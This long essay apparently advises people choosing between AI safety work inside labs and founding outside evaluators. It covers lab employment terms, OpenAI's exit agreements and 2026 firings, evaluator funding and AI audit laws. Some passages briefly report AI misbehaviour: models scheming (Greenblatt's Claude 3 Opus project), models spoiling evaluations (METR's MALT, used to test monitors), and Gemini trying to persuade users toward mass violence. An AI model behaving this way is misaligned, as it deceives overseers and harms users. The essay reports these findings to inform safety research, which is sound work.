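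On this view, an employee's value depends heavily on how many others already do the job. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, but thinks an extra person at Anthropic contributes much less to putting safety measures in place, because many colleagues would do it anyway. People outside will outnumber the ten inside, so Shlegeris wants them to develop methods now that a small team could adopt on a small budget.

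Readers of the essay disagreed most about its practical assumptions. Shlegeris imagined the group having 3% of the company's computing power. Ten people among about 1,000 researchers would be 1% of the staff, and one commenter thought 0.3% of the computing power was more realistic, because the company would value their work less than other research. Superalignment, a much larger and better-connected team, reportedly got 1% to 2%, which makes 3% look optimistic. The commenter still thought people could do useful work with 0.3%.

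The same commenter, drawing on experience at Google, objected more strongly to the idea that measures could inconvenience nobody, because in a large company even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone. Other readers pointed out that management could compartmentalize information or stop hiring people who worry about these risks. One participant conceded that some of the ten would need political skill unusual among safety researchers.

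The basic argument still holds despite these objections, though for fewer people than the slogan "Ten is much better than zero" suggests. It seems right for experienced engineers who can build a working monitor and get colleagues to tolerate it, but it gives a new graduate much less reason to join a careless lab.

### What the job costs

Lab employees generally need approval before they publish. The company has ordinary commercial reasons to require it, but it also has the most reason to withhold findings that make its product look dangerous. This limits what the ten employees can achieve with the first task Shlegeris gives them. Their evidence of risk can still persuade people within the company, but it can't alert other labs or the government if the company withholds it.

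For the same reason, a method may end up protecting only one company's models. Superalignment's founders planned to share their results widely and counted the safety of other companies' models as part of their job. Some work done inside labs does spread. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those companies could read and imitate a published policy, but they would find it much harder to copy a safeguard that relied on Anthropic's private training code.

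An employer can also reassign the people running a project. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, lost two heads within a year. The company moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the role to become an intern on a healthcare team. Candela presented this as a welcome return to writing code, and a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Even a reassignment that isn't a punishment can disrupt a project, and an employee who starts a three-year study depends on the company still supporting it in the third year.

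Pay is a less visible problem. Labs often give staff equity, so a researcher may lose money by reporting a finding that delays a release. Pay schemes also often reward people for staying, and 80,000 Hours says some employees leave later than they think they should. If they keep their equity after leaving, this can worry later employers that value independence, such as governments and evaluation organisations. Several people have founded outside evaluators after a few years at a lab, and anyone hoping to do the same would benefit from finding out early whether they could sell their equity.

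Working at a lab may also change people's views. Most of their colleagues think the company is doing something worthwhile, and some people warned 80,000 Hours that this could change newcomers' minds for bad reasons. Their minds could also change for good reasons, since staff see evidence that critics don't, and it is hard for employees to tell which has happened. A partial remedy is to write down before starting which events would be a reason to leave, and to give the list to a friend who works elsewhere.

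### OpenAI's exit agreements

A lab may still control what employees say after they leave. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. If they broke the agreement, or even acknowledged that it existed, OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned. People who refused to sign were told they would lose the equity anyway.

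Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it. According to Kahn, Altman also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and offered to fix the paperwork for former employees who asked. OpenAI ended the practice after the public outcry.

The threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. Some of the people who told Kahn about Superalignment's computing power stayed anonymous because they feared losing equity. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company. Few people can afford to do that. While the agreements were in force, an outsider judging OpenAI by its former employees' public statements would have got too favourable a picture.

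### The October 2026 firings

Two years later, the argument was about what current employees could say to outsiders. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR, which was investigating from outside. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

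All three say they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control. In the summer, Balesni and others wrote a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide a model's chain of thought. According to the Journal's later account, which appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after the news site The Information reported on 1 September that the latest Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

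Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who was then helping METR analyse the logs of the attack, denies giving reporters confidential information. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

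The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang was told the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked.

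OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Their full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They also said that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and they denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. OpenAI has published no evidence for its account, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

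Nobody outside the company can tell which side is right about the confidential information. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, the researchers claim in their own letter that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. If so, the company was tolerating a good deal of open dissent, which helps its case a little. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the person who deals with an outside investigator.

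In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024, reportedly over an alleged leak. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a memo about poor security with the board, and that the company told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. In both cases, the company cited how the employee had handled information, and the employee suspected that their criticism was the real cause. Confidentiality rules broad enough to protect a lab's secrets will often cover conversations that safety staff need to have, so the same dispute could easily happen again.

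The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking to outsiders. Korbak says some have told him they are now afraid to, but there is no independent measure of how many.

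### Whether safety work excuses or speeds up development

Some critics think that people who want AI to be safe shouldn't take these jobs at all. One of their arguments is that the jobs help with safety-washing, or using safety work to make a company look more careful than it is. A lab that employs respected safety researchers can more easily reassure regulators, customers and recruits, whether or not it acts on the researchers' findings. Superalignment fits this description well, because OpenAI got credit for its promise as soon as it was announced.

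They also argue that safety work speeds up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains it to produce answers they prefer, began as a way to make models do what people want. It also made them much more useful, and therefore easier to sell. 80,000 Hours considers the general worry about acceleration very powerful, since most jobs at a lab help it build stronger systems sooner.

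Some critics say safety work inside a lab mainly gives the company good publicity. People who join can reply that the work sometimes changes what the lab does, as it did with GPT-6.1. An employee's good name may help the company's image, but that could be acceptable if the employee also prevents a dangerous release. A weaker reply is that a company that only wanted good publicity could get it more cheaply than by funding research on scheming, which most customers have never heard of. Such research can still help the company recruit, because many talented researchers care about these risks and prefer employers who seem to share their concern.

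80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall even if it also accelerates AI progress, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does. It also describes a more ambitious defence, that if a lab holds back now while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, progress may come in a faster and more dangerous burst later. An unusually responsible lab might also do some good by staying ahead of careless ones. These arguments could be correct, but they shouldn't carry much weight in an individual's decision, because they would excuse nearly any job at a lab that its staff considered responsible, and staff have an obvious motive to see their lab that way.

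Applicants also tell themselves that someone else would take the job if they didn't, but 80,000 Hours rejects this as an excuse for harmful work. A lab that makes someone an offer presumably thinks they will do the job better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that good candidates are scarce. For the same reasons, a skilled person who takes a job doing useful work also adds something. This reasoning doesn't show whether a particular job is useful or harmful.

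Much of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could count how often safety findings have delayed or changed a release, and compare the computing power that labs promised to safety teams with what they delivered. They could also survey new employees about risk and repeat the survey two years later, though this would show only whether their views had changed, not whether they had become more accurate. It would be harder to measure how much a particular method sped up development, or how good the next candidate for a job would have been. So far the public evidence on all of these questions comes mostly from a few episodes at OpenAI, whose internal disputes have become public most often, so it may be a poor guide to Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

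Some people believe it is wrong to help a company build something that could cause a catastrophe, even if their own part in it makes the catastrophe less likely. This is a moral objection, so better data on release decisions wouldn't settle it. People who hold this view should work elsewhere. Everyone else still has to ask whether the particular job on offer would reduce risk.

### Questions to ask before accepting

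An applicant has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and signing it. It makes sense to get the important answers in writing and to ask former employees whether the company has kept similar promises.

- How much computing power will the project have each quarter, as a number of processors or hours? Who can refuse a request for more? A percentage is of little use without a base and a timetable.
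- Whom does the team's manager report to, and does that person's success depend on releasing models on time? Has a finding from this team ever delayed a release?
- Who approves publication, how long do they have, and what counts as a good reason to refuse? Could the researcher publish an unfavourable result with commercial secrets removed?
- Who can cancel the project or move its staff to product work? If the company cancels it, may the researcher continue the idea elsewhere?
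- Which outside researchers may staff talk to, about what, and through which channels? Does permission to discuss a topic cover personal phones and messaging apps?
- Where can an employee take a safety concern if their manager dismisses it? In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Schatz's office asked about its reporting channels and to whom they report, which is a good question for any lab.
- What will the company ask a departing employee to sign, and what happens to their equity if they refuse? An applicant should ask to see the actual exit documents.

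## Starting independently: reasons, money, people and tools

Some of the best-known people in outside evaluation used to work at labs. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher and founded the organisation that became METR. She thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations. According to TIME, she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and also expected to be more comfortable, and more effective, arguing for safety practices from outside. "I am not very good at navigating political things," she said.

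Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. He had led a team working on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, and Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to continue that work with fewer constraints. The rules on publishing were a large part of the problem. Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publishing policy, and in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* he accepted that a company can reasonably limit what its staff publish, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, since it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

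Working independently also gives a group more control over its agenda. Barnes told the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluators inside a lab are always rushing to finish before the next release and have to justify safety work by showing that it helps the product. METR can decide that testing a particular model isn't very important and do something else. Barnes thought government institutes were more politically constrained and less certain to exist in a few years. Labs also find it easier to work informally with a small nonprofit, because they don't have to involve their government relations staff.

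Barnes was probably right about being more effective outside. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). No employee of one of those companies could have done that, because its rivals would never have given them access. But METR took about four years to reach that point, and published accounts favour founders who succeeded, because those whose organisations failed give fewer interviews. Barnes and Brundage also started with years of experience inside a lab and contacts among its staff, which a new graduate doesn't have.

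### Choosing a legal form

An outside team can start as a project of an existing organisation, without a legal entity of its own. This lets it find out whether the work is any good before it has to set up a board, a payroll and accounts. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. It became a separate organisation more than a year later, in December 2023.

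METR is now a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the standard form of American charity. Donors can usually deduct their gifts from tax, and some grantmakers fund only or mainly such charities, as a commenter pointed out under METR's fundraising appeal. But a charity can't sell shares to investors or give them to staff, and American law limits how much it can lobby.

An independent project can be a for-profit company. CNBC (2026) reports that Vals AI, a startup that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will expect a profit, so it needs customers. Many businesses would pay to know which model does their work best, but few besides labs and governments would pay to know whether a model is scheming.

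A public benefit company can take investment and pay dividends, but its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. This gives the founders some protection if they turn down profitable work that would harm the mission. It doesn't make the company independent, since Anthropic, an AI lab, also has this form.

A charity seems the best default for a team that mainly wants to test AI models for dangerous abilities or check labs' safety claims, because the team's most obvious paying customers would be the companies it is judging. A team selling a monitoring tool to thousands of businesses has less reason to avoid investors.

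### How much money it takes

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. Impala, a charity database, lists the same revenue and $8.2 million in expenses in *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. METR's first large institutional grant came that October, two years after Barnes started. The grant was about $17 million of a $38 million joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The donors include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, neither of whom specialises in AI safety.

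In late 2025, METR estimated that each of its three main lines of research could make good use of about $5 million in the following year. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Donors may pay these out over several years, so the increase in METR's annual income is probably smaller than it appears from these figures.

New groups can start with much less money. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant for Apart Research to run a six-month task force that tests whether AI models manipulate people. It also describes $500,000 for a team at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, to develop manipulation tests for European regulators. Each budget covers one well-defined project, and a team with $200,000 can't also maintain a test for years or investigate an incident at short notice.

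AVERI is an example of what a new organisation can produce in its first year. By the end of August it had published a framework, with 47 co-authors, for auditing AI companies, and had a pilot to show how auditors could get secure access to non-public information. It had also endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The framework defines four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and uses limited inside information, while one at the highest lasts years, has full access and is designed to detect deliberate deception by the company.

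This is a lot for eight months, though AVERI made it easier by choosing not to carry out audits itself. It needs people who can write, persuade and organise, but not a large engineering team. One drawback of this choice, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out, is that AVERI's blueprint leaves open who will do the audits and on what basis.

Even an established nonprofit can misjudge how much its donors will give. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, held its first fundraiser in six years and aimed for $6 million. It raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from a single fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, about three times what the whole campaign had raised.

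Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded largely by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totalling $34.6 million, of which the latest was $22.7 million. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several organisations could run short of money in the same year. A new group that applies there also competes with those organisations for grants.

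METR depends less on any one funder. The funding sources it names include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI risk. METR refuses money from labs, and now also from anyone who works at a leading lab. It used to consider donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, for up to half of its funding. The change removes a conflict of interest, but it also excludes many of the people who understand the work best and can afford to support it.

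### Competing with labs for staff

Salaries are likely to be the largest cost for a team that hires machine learning researchers. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers base pay of $250,000 to $450,000 a year, and more for exceptional people. Ten researchers in the middle of that range would cost $3.5 million a year before benefits, computers or rent. Apart's six-month grant is less than one year's base pay at the bottom of the range.

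Barnes says METR roughly matches the cash that AI companies pay, but it can't match their equity. Barnes's rough guess is that METR might have to pay about ten times as much to compete with the whole package.

Labs also put far more effort into recruiting. METR has lost time to competitors who take candidates out to dinner, criticise other employers and make offers that expire quickly. Barnes thinks much of this wastes everyone's time and doesn't want to imitate it. That is admirable, but METR presumably loses some hires as a result.

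A small team also has trouble offering mentorship. Barnes described experienced candidates who turned METR down because they wanted to learn from more senior people, whereas METR had hoped they would be the senior people. A founder who first recruits two respected researchers will therefore find the next five much easier to attract.

For outside teams, a shortage of people is partly a shortage of money, since more money buys higher salaries. METR said in its fundraising appeal that money limited its recruiting to some degree. In the podcast, Barnes thought hiring was the tighter limit, because only an enormous rise in pay would change many candidates' minds. Later events mostly support Barnes's view. In September 2026, soon after METR had raised its $71 million, Barnes said it was still struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit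 evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A month is too short to hire many people with a large donation, so the money may still help. In October, CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time employees at METR.

METR sometimes hires people from the labs. In 2025 it hired Tom Cunningham, an economist and former data scientist at OpenAI. A new group could also look for people whom labs compete for less, such as virologists, auditors or investigators, if its project can use them. Barnes has found it particularly hard to find senior software engineers, so good engineers who aren't AI specialists may be more useful to outside teams than they realise.

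An independent team also needs someone to handle security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and others later probed its public-facing systems. METR (2026) reported in August that both it and its security consultants believe nobody reached sensitive information. A team that holds a lab's secrets is an attractive target because it may be easier to break into than the lab. Before asking for confidential access, a founder should budget for someone who knows how to protect the information.

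### Computing power and who controls it

Barnes doesn't consider access to computing power a strong reason to join a lab. METR uses labs' models for free, and it can also buy processors for its own experiments and run good open-weight models. But METR is unusually well placed because labs want its evaluations. A less famous group will more often depend on credits, which are limited free allowances of a company's computing services.

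*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examines how this kind of dependence affects evaluators. Its framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access covers the terms on which others supply those resources, and adequacy is whether the resources are good enough for the purpose. The framework counts an evaluator as independent if it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going without a supplier's approval.

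They applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four of them, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while Africans contributed things like data and translation. In five, Africans led the design but had no control over infrastructure. In the other three, Africans led the design and had at least some control over infrastructure, though a lack of money or staff limited what they could do.

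The last group has the most useful examples for a founder with little money. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation grant, for a speech recognition study. SAfriSenti, a South African language project, had no outside funding. It used university hardware, some rented cloud computing and volunteers to label data. The researchers rated only these two projects highly for independence. Lelapa AI, also in South Africa, had eight powerful processors through free Microsoft credits and was only partly independent.

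No project gained more than partial independence just by leading the design. Adan and colleagues admit that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few to establish the pattern statistically, but the individual cases are persuasive. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing power, each with its own application. None of the five benchmarking projects documented any computing power beyond its current work, so none could be sure of being able to test the next model.

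More money wouldn't always have fixed the problem. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card. African hospitals supplied the images, but researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did the analysis. Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work among richer countries in three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running them.

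The framework treats a charitable grant as something the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counts a company's credits as partial control. That is fair for a single project but too generous to grants over a longer period. Over five years, an organisation with one main grantmaker may be no more secure than one with several suppliers of credits. The paper recognises the wider problem and calls for funding and access that last several years.

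By the same rules, METR would probably get a mixed score, since it designs its own tests and has its own money but uses a lot of free model access from labs. A founder can reduce this dependence fairly cheaply by making sure the most important tests also run on an open-weight model and rented processors. If a lab then withdraws its credits, the team loses one set of results but can continue the project.

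### How an outside test comes to be used

Anyone can publish a test without asking a lab's permission. They can put the questions and software online, run the test on public models and report the scores. Other people may adopt the test because it measures something they care about and saves them from building their own. Labs can include the results in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Governments can use the test in their own evaluations, and an embarrassing result can push a company to act.

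METR's time-horizon measure is a good example of the public route. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. The result was easy to grasp, even for people who had never heard of AI benchmarks, because it measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. Forecasters took it up, and other groups now use METR's data in their analyses, as Mozilla did to compare open and closed models. METR also publishes evaluations of new models' autonomous abilities. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks several of these as partnerships with the developer, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

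Labs have used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, in their own publications. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the company Scale AI, and Anthropic included a score on it when announcing Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Labs like tests their latest model does well on, so they adopt tests of ability more readily than tests that could show a model is dangerous.

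Governments can adopt a tool quickly if it is ready to use. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of examples in which models behaved in ways that could spoil an evaluation. By the time METR's *Progress Report* (2025) appeared a few weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute had used the collection to test how reliably different monitoring systems detect such behaviour. The institute could download the collection without a partnership or contract.

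FAR.AI's work on persuasion had a more direct effect on a product. Its Attempt to Persuade test showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when someone made the same request directly. Founders Pledge reports that after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI then began developing tests for a group that works with the EU's AI Office. Founders Pledge was arguing for a grant, so it had a reason to credit FAR.AI generously, and Google may already have had similar plans. Still, a specific failure that anyone could reproduce on a public model is about the strongest evidence an outside team can offer a company.

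Ideas can spread, just as tools can. In September 2023, METR described the basic components of responsible scaling policies such as Anthropic's. By February 2025, METR could list published safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR says most major developers now have such policies. But the companies wrote their own versions and could make them as weak as they liked.

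### Ways an outside project can fail

The most common failure is probably that nobody uses the work. This is hard to measure because an unused test leaves little trace. Timing is one cause. None of the African benchmarking projects had access to models before release, so their results arrived after the companies had made their decisions. Lack of resources is another. Qhala, which critiqued the medical benchmark HealthBench, proposed alternatives that it couldn't build without others' infrastructure.

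Inventors can also have little say in how their work is used once others adopt it. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for a joint international test in 2025, but the lead institutes ran them and used their own scoring system. That system's automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenyan staff were well placed to check the Kiswahili results.

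A successful test may not stay useful for long. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Less than two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's announcement. The test's makers have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions, which models will presumably master too.

METR ran into the same problem within months. Most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon results took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 the best models could already complete many of them. METR had to build longer tasks, which cost more because skilled people must be paid to do them for comparison. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, a team that needs eight-hour tasks today would need 128-hour tasks in 28 months, and each human attempt would take more than three working weeks. A founder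 should treat a test as something to maintain, like software, and ask funders to cover the second version along with the first.

Outsiders can also repeat work that a lab has done privately. A team can reduce this risk, though not eliminate it, by describing its plan to lab researchers early and watching for signs that they have seen it before. The risk may be smaller than it looks. Barnes has a long list of basic experiments that, as far as she knows, nobody has tried, such as removing stories about scheming AI from a model's training data. If a lab did get the same result but didn't share it, publishing it still helps everyone else.

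### Terms of service and safe harbour

A company's terms of service can forbid the behaviour that a safety test requires. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it to, and the company's automated systems may flag the tester as a criminal. The company can then close the account, which ends the project, or threaten to sue.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith. Under its legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting problems. Under its technical part, the company promises not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. Researchers need both protections because they can't finish an experiment without an account, and they may be afraid to publish it if they could be sued.

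Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop broadly supported the idea. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that existing legal protections cover people who look for security flaws in software. They don't clearly cover people who look for bias, discrimination or harmful answers, because a model that gives a racist reply hasn't been hacked. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it isn't clear whom a researcher should tell about a flaw that affects every product built on a model.

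The main difficulty with a safe harbour is deciding who qualifies. If anyone can claim to be a researcher, criminals will claim it too. If the lab decides, it can exclude its critics. Requiring testers to register with a university or another independent body would help with both problems, though it could leave out skilled people who work alone.

It is also unclear how much research the current rules prevent. Geiger said examples of abandoned projects would help make the case to lawmakers, which suggests that the campaign didn't have many. But people who drop a project out of fear rarely announce it, so a lack of examples is weak evidence that the rules prevent little research. Until the law is clearer, a team planning to probe a closed model should read the terms first and, if the terms forbid the test, ask the company for written permission. If the company refuses, the team can often do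 much of the work on an open-weight model. It should also keep a record of the refusal, because Geiger was looking for that kind of evidence.

### The demand that laws and pledges create

For most of the field's history, labs decided whether outsiders could test their models. Several laws and promises from 2025 and 2026 should increase demand for evaluators. CNBC and MINT Research describe the ones below.

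| Law or promise | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two California laws | One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations; the other creates a state register of AI auditors | Governor Newsom signed both in September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries | Signed in July 2026; the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 |
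| FRONTIER Act | Would give independent verification organisations a role in federal law | A bill in Congress since July 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time | In use, for the companies that signed |
| White House accord | Encourages each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary; President Trump called it "morally binding" |

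An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed the idea in June 2025 and later helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that governments have to oversee these bodies, because evaluators that depend on a few labs for income will be tempted to approve whatever the labs show them. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California laws. A licence or a register makes auditors easier to find and trust, but it doesn't oblige a lab to hire one.

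SB 315 is the clearest source of paid work, since it makes the audits compulsory. Not many AI developers earn more than $500 million a year, so auditors will have few customers, and each will be important to the firm that audits it. The work is also narrower than many safety researchers might hope. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its rules, so a company with weak rules can still pass.

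Large firms will compete for this business. Accenture already works with Anthropic. In February 2025 the American government's AI safety institute chose Scale AI, a well-funded company, as its first independent evaluator, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. A team of five is unlikely to win a contract to audit all of OpenAI, but it could supply a specialised test to the firm that does, or check whether that firm's tests measure what they are supposed to. Barnes has similarly suggested that larger organisations run evaluations for many companies while METR continues to do research and reviews the quality of those evaluations.

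The AI Office in Brussels is a more realistic customer for small groups. It doesn't have enough staff to enforce the safety standards it is responsible for, and nonprofits such as METR and FAR.AI already provide some of the technical help. Public contracts don't depend on pleasing a lab, though they can be slow to arrive and come with the agency's own priorities.

These measures don't settle who should pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. When Barnes discussed the question with 80,000 Hours, labs had put about $10 million into a fund run by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Barnes thought they could easily afford much more, and that a pool would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any single lab's opinion of it. A team that starts at the beginning of 2027 will have to cover at least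 a year of salaries before the Illinois audits begin, so for now its budget should be based on grants it already has rather than contracts the new laws might bring.

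## How outside teams have fared when working with labs

METR took part in most of the collaborations described here and wrote many of the public accounts of them. It has unusually good contacts at the labs, so a newer team should probably expect somewhat worse conditions.

### The first pilots, and a gap

By mid-2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. OpenAI gave METR several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it later released, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems. METR also couldn't fine-tune the versions it had. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that METR would need the final version and its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the risks it was testing for.

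METR worked under nondisclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect the release. OpenAI also gave a handful of other safety researchers early access to GPT-4, on condition that they kept the programme's existence secret. One participant had the impression that the company wanted to keep the model itself secret.

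Many people believed that METR was auditing the labs and would speak up if it found something alarming. METR later wrote that it had only run informal pilots of what an audit might involve, and that nobody should regard GPT-4 or Claude as audited. It worried about safety-washing, because its name could make the labs look more closely supervised than they were.

For a while after that, METR seems to have had no special access. A blogger who surveyed the labs' public statements in 2024 found only one recent case of a lab sharing a model with outside evaluators before release. In that case, Google DeepMind gave the UK's AI Safety Institute a Gemini model with its safety training still in place and didn't allow fine-tuning. The labs did report a lot of external red-teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. But by the blogger's rough estimate, each red-teamer spent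 about ten hours on a model, while an evaluation team brings standardised tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop.

The labs had some reasons for not sharing more. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of scientific and engineering support from its own staff. An outsider who sees a model early might also leak its features, its release date or an embarrassing example of its behaviour. METR, for its part, couldn't promise to test every leading lab's models thoroughly at short notice. But it thought the labs' unwillingness to share was the bigger obstacle, because it could have done useful work that took much less effort than a full evaluation, such as commenting on a lab's test plans. Later events mostly support METR's view, since the labs were sharing far more in 2026 even though METR was still a small organisation.

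### Ryan Greenblatt's contract with Anthropic

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt arranged to work with Anthropic on a single research project, which aimed to show scheming arising fairly naturally in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model. With employee-level access, Greenblatt could redo some of the Redwood experiments more simply and add new ones. The main collaborators inside the company were two members of its Alignment Stress-Testing team.

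Greenblatt became a contractor because that was the most convenient way to arrange the access. Greenblatt would have preferred not to take Anthropic's money and asked for as little as possible. A token wage of $1 wasn't possible, but the pay was less than the job would otherwise have offered and included no equity.

Anthropic let Greenblatt publish the contract's confidentiality section. It covers anything that people outside the company don't generally know, including research ideas, algorithms and the names and pay of staff. The duty continues after the contract ends, and lapses only when the information becomes widely known through no fault of the contractor. Until then, the contractor needs written permission for each disclosure. American trade secrets law adds an exception for people who report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer. Greenblatt had no obligation to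 avoid criticising Anthropic.

Greenblatt finished and published the project, and thought it had gone extremely well. Anthropic probably found the request easy to grant, because it involved one person with a nearly complete project and the company's own researchers wanted to work on it. Anthropic's communications team still checked Greenblatt's online comment announcing the arrangement. Some readers of that comment worried that anyone hoping for such access again would be less critical of the company.

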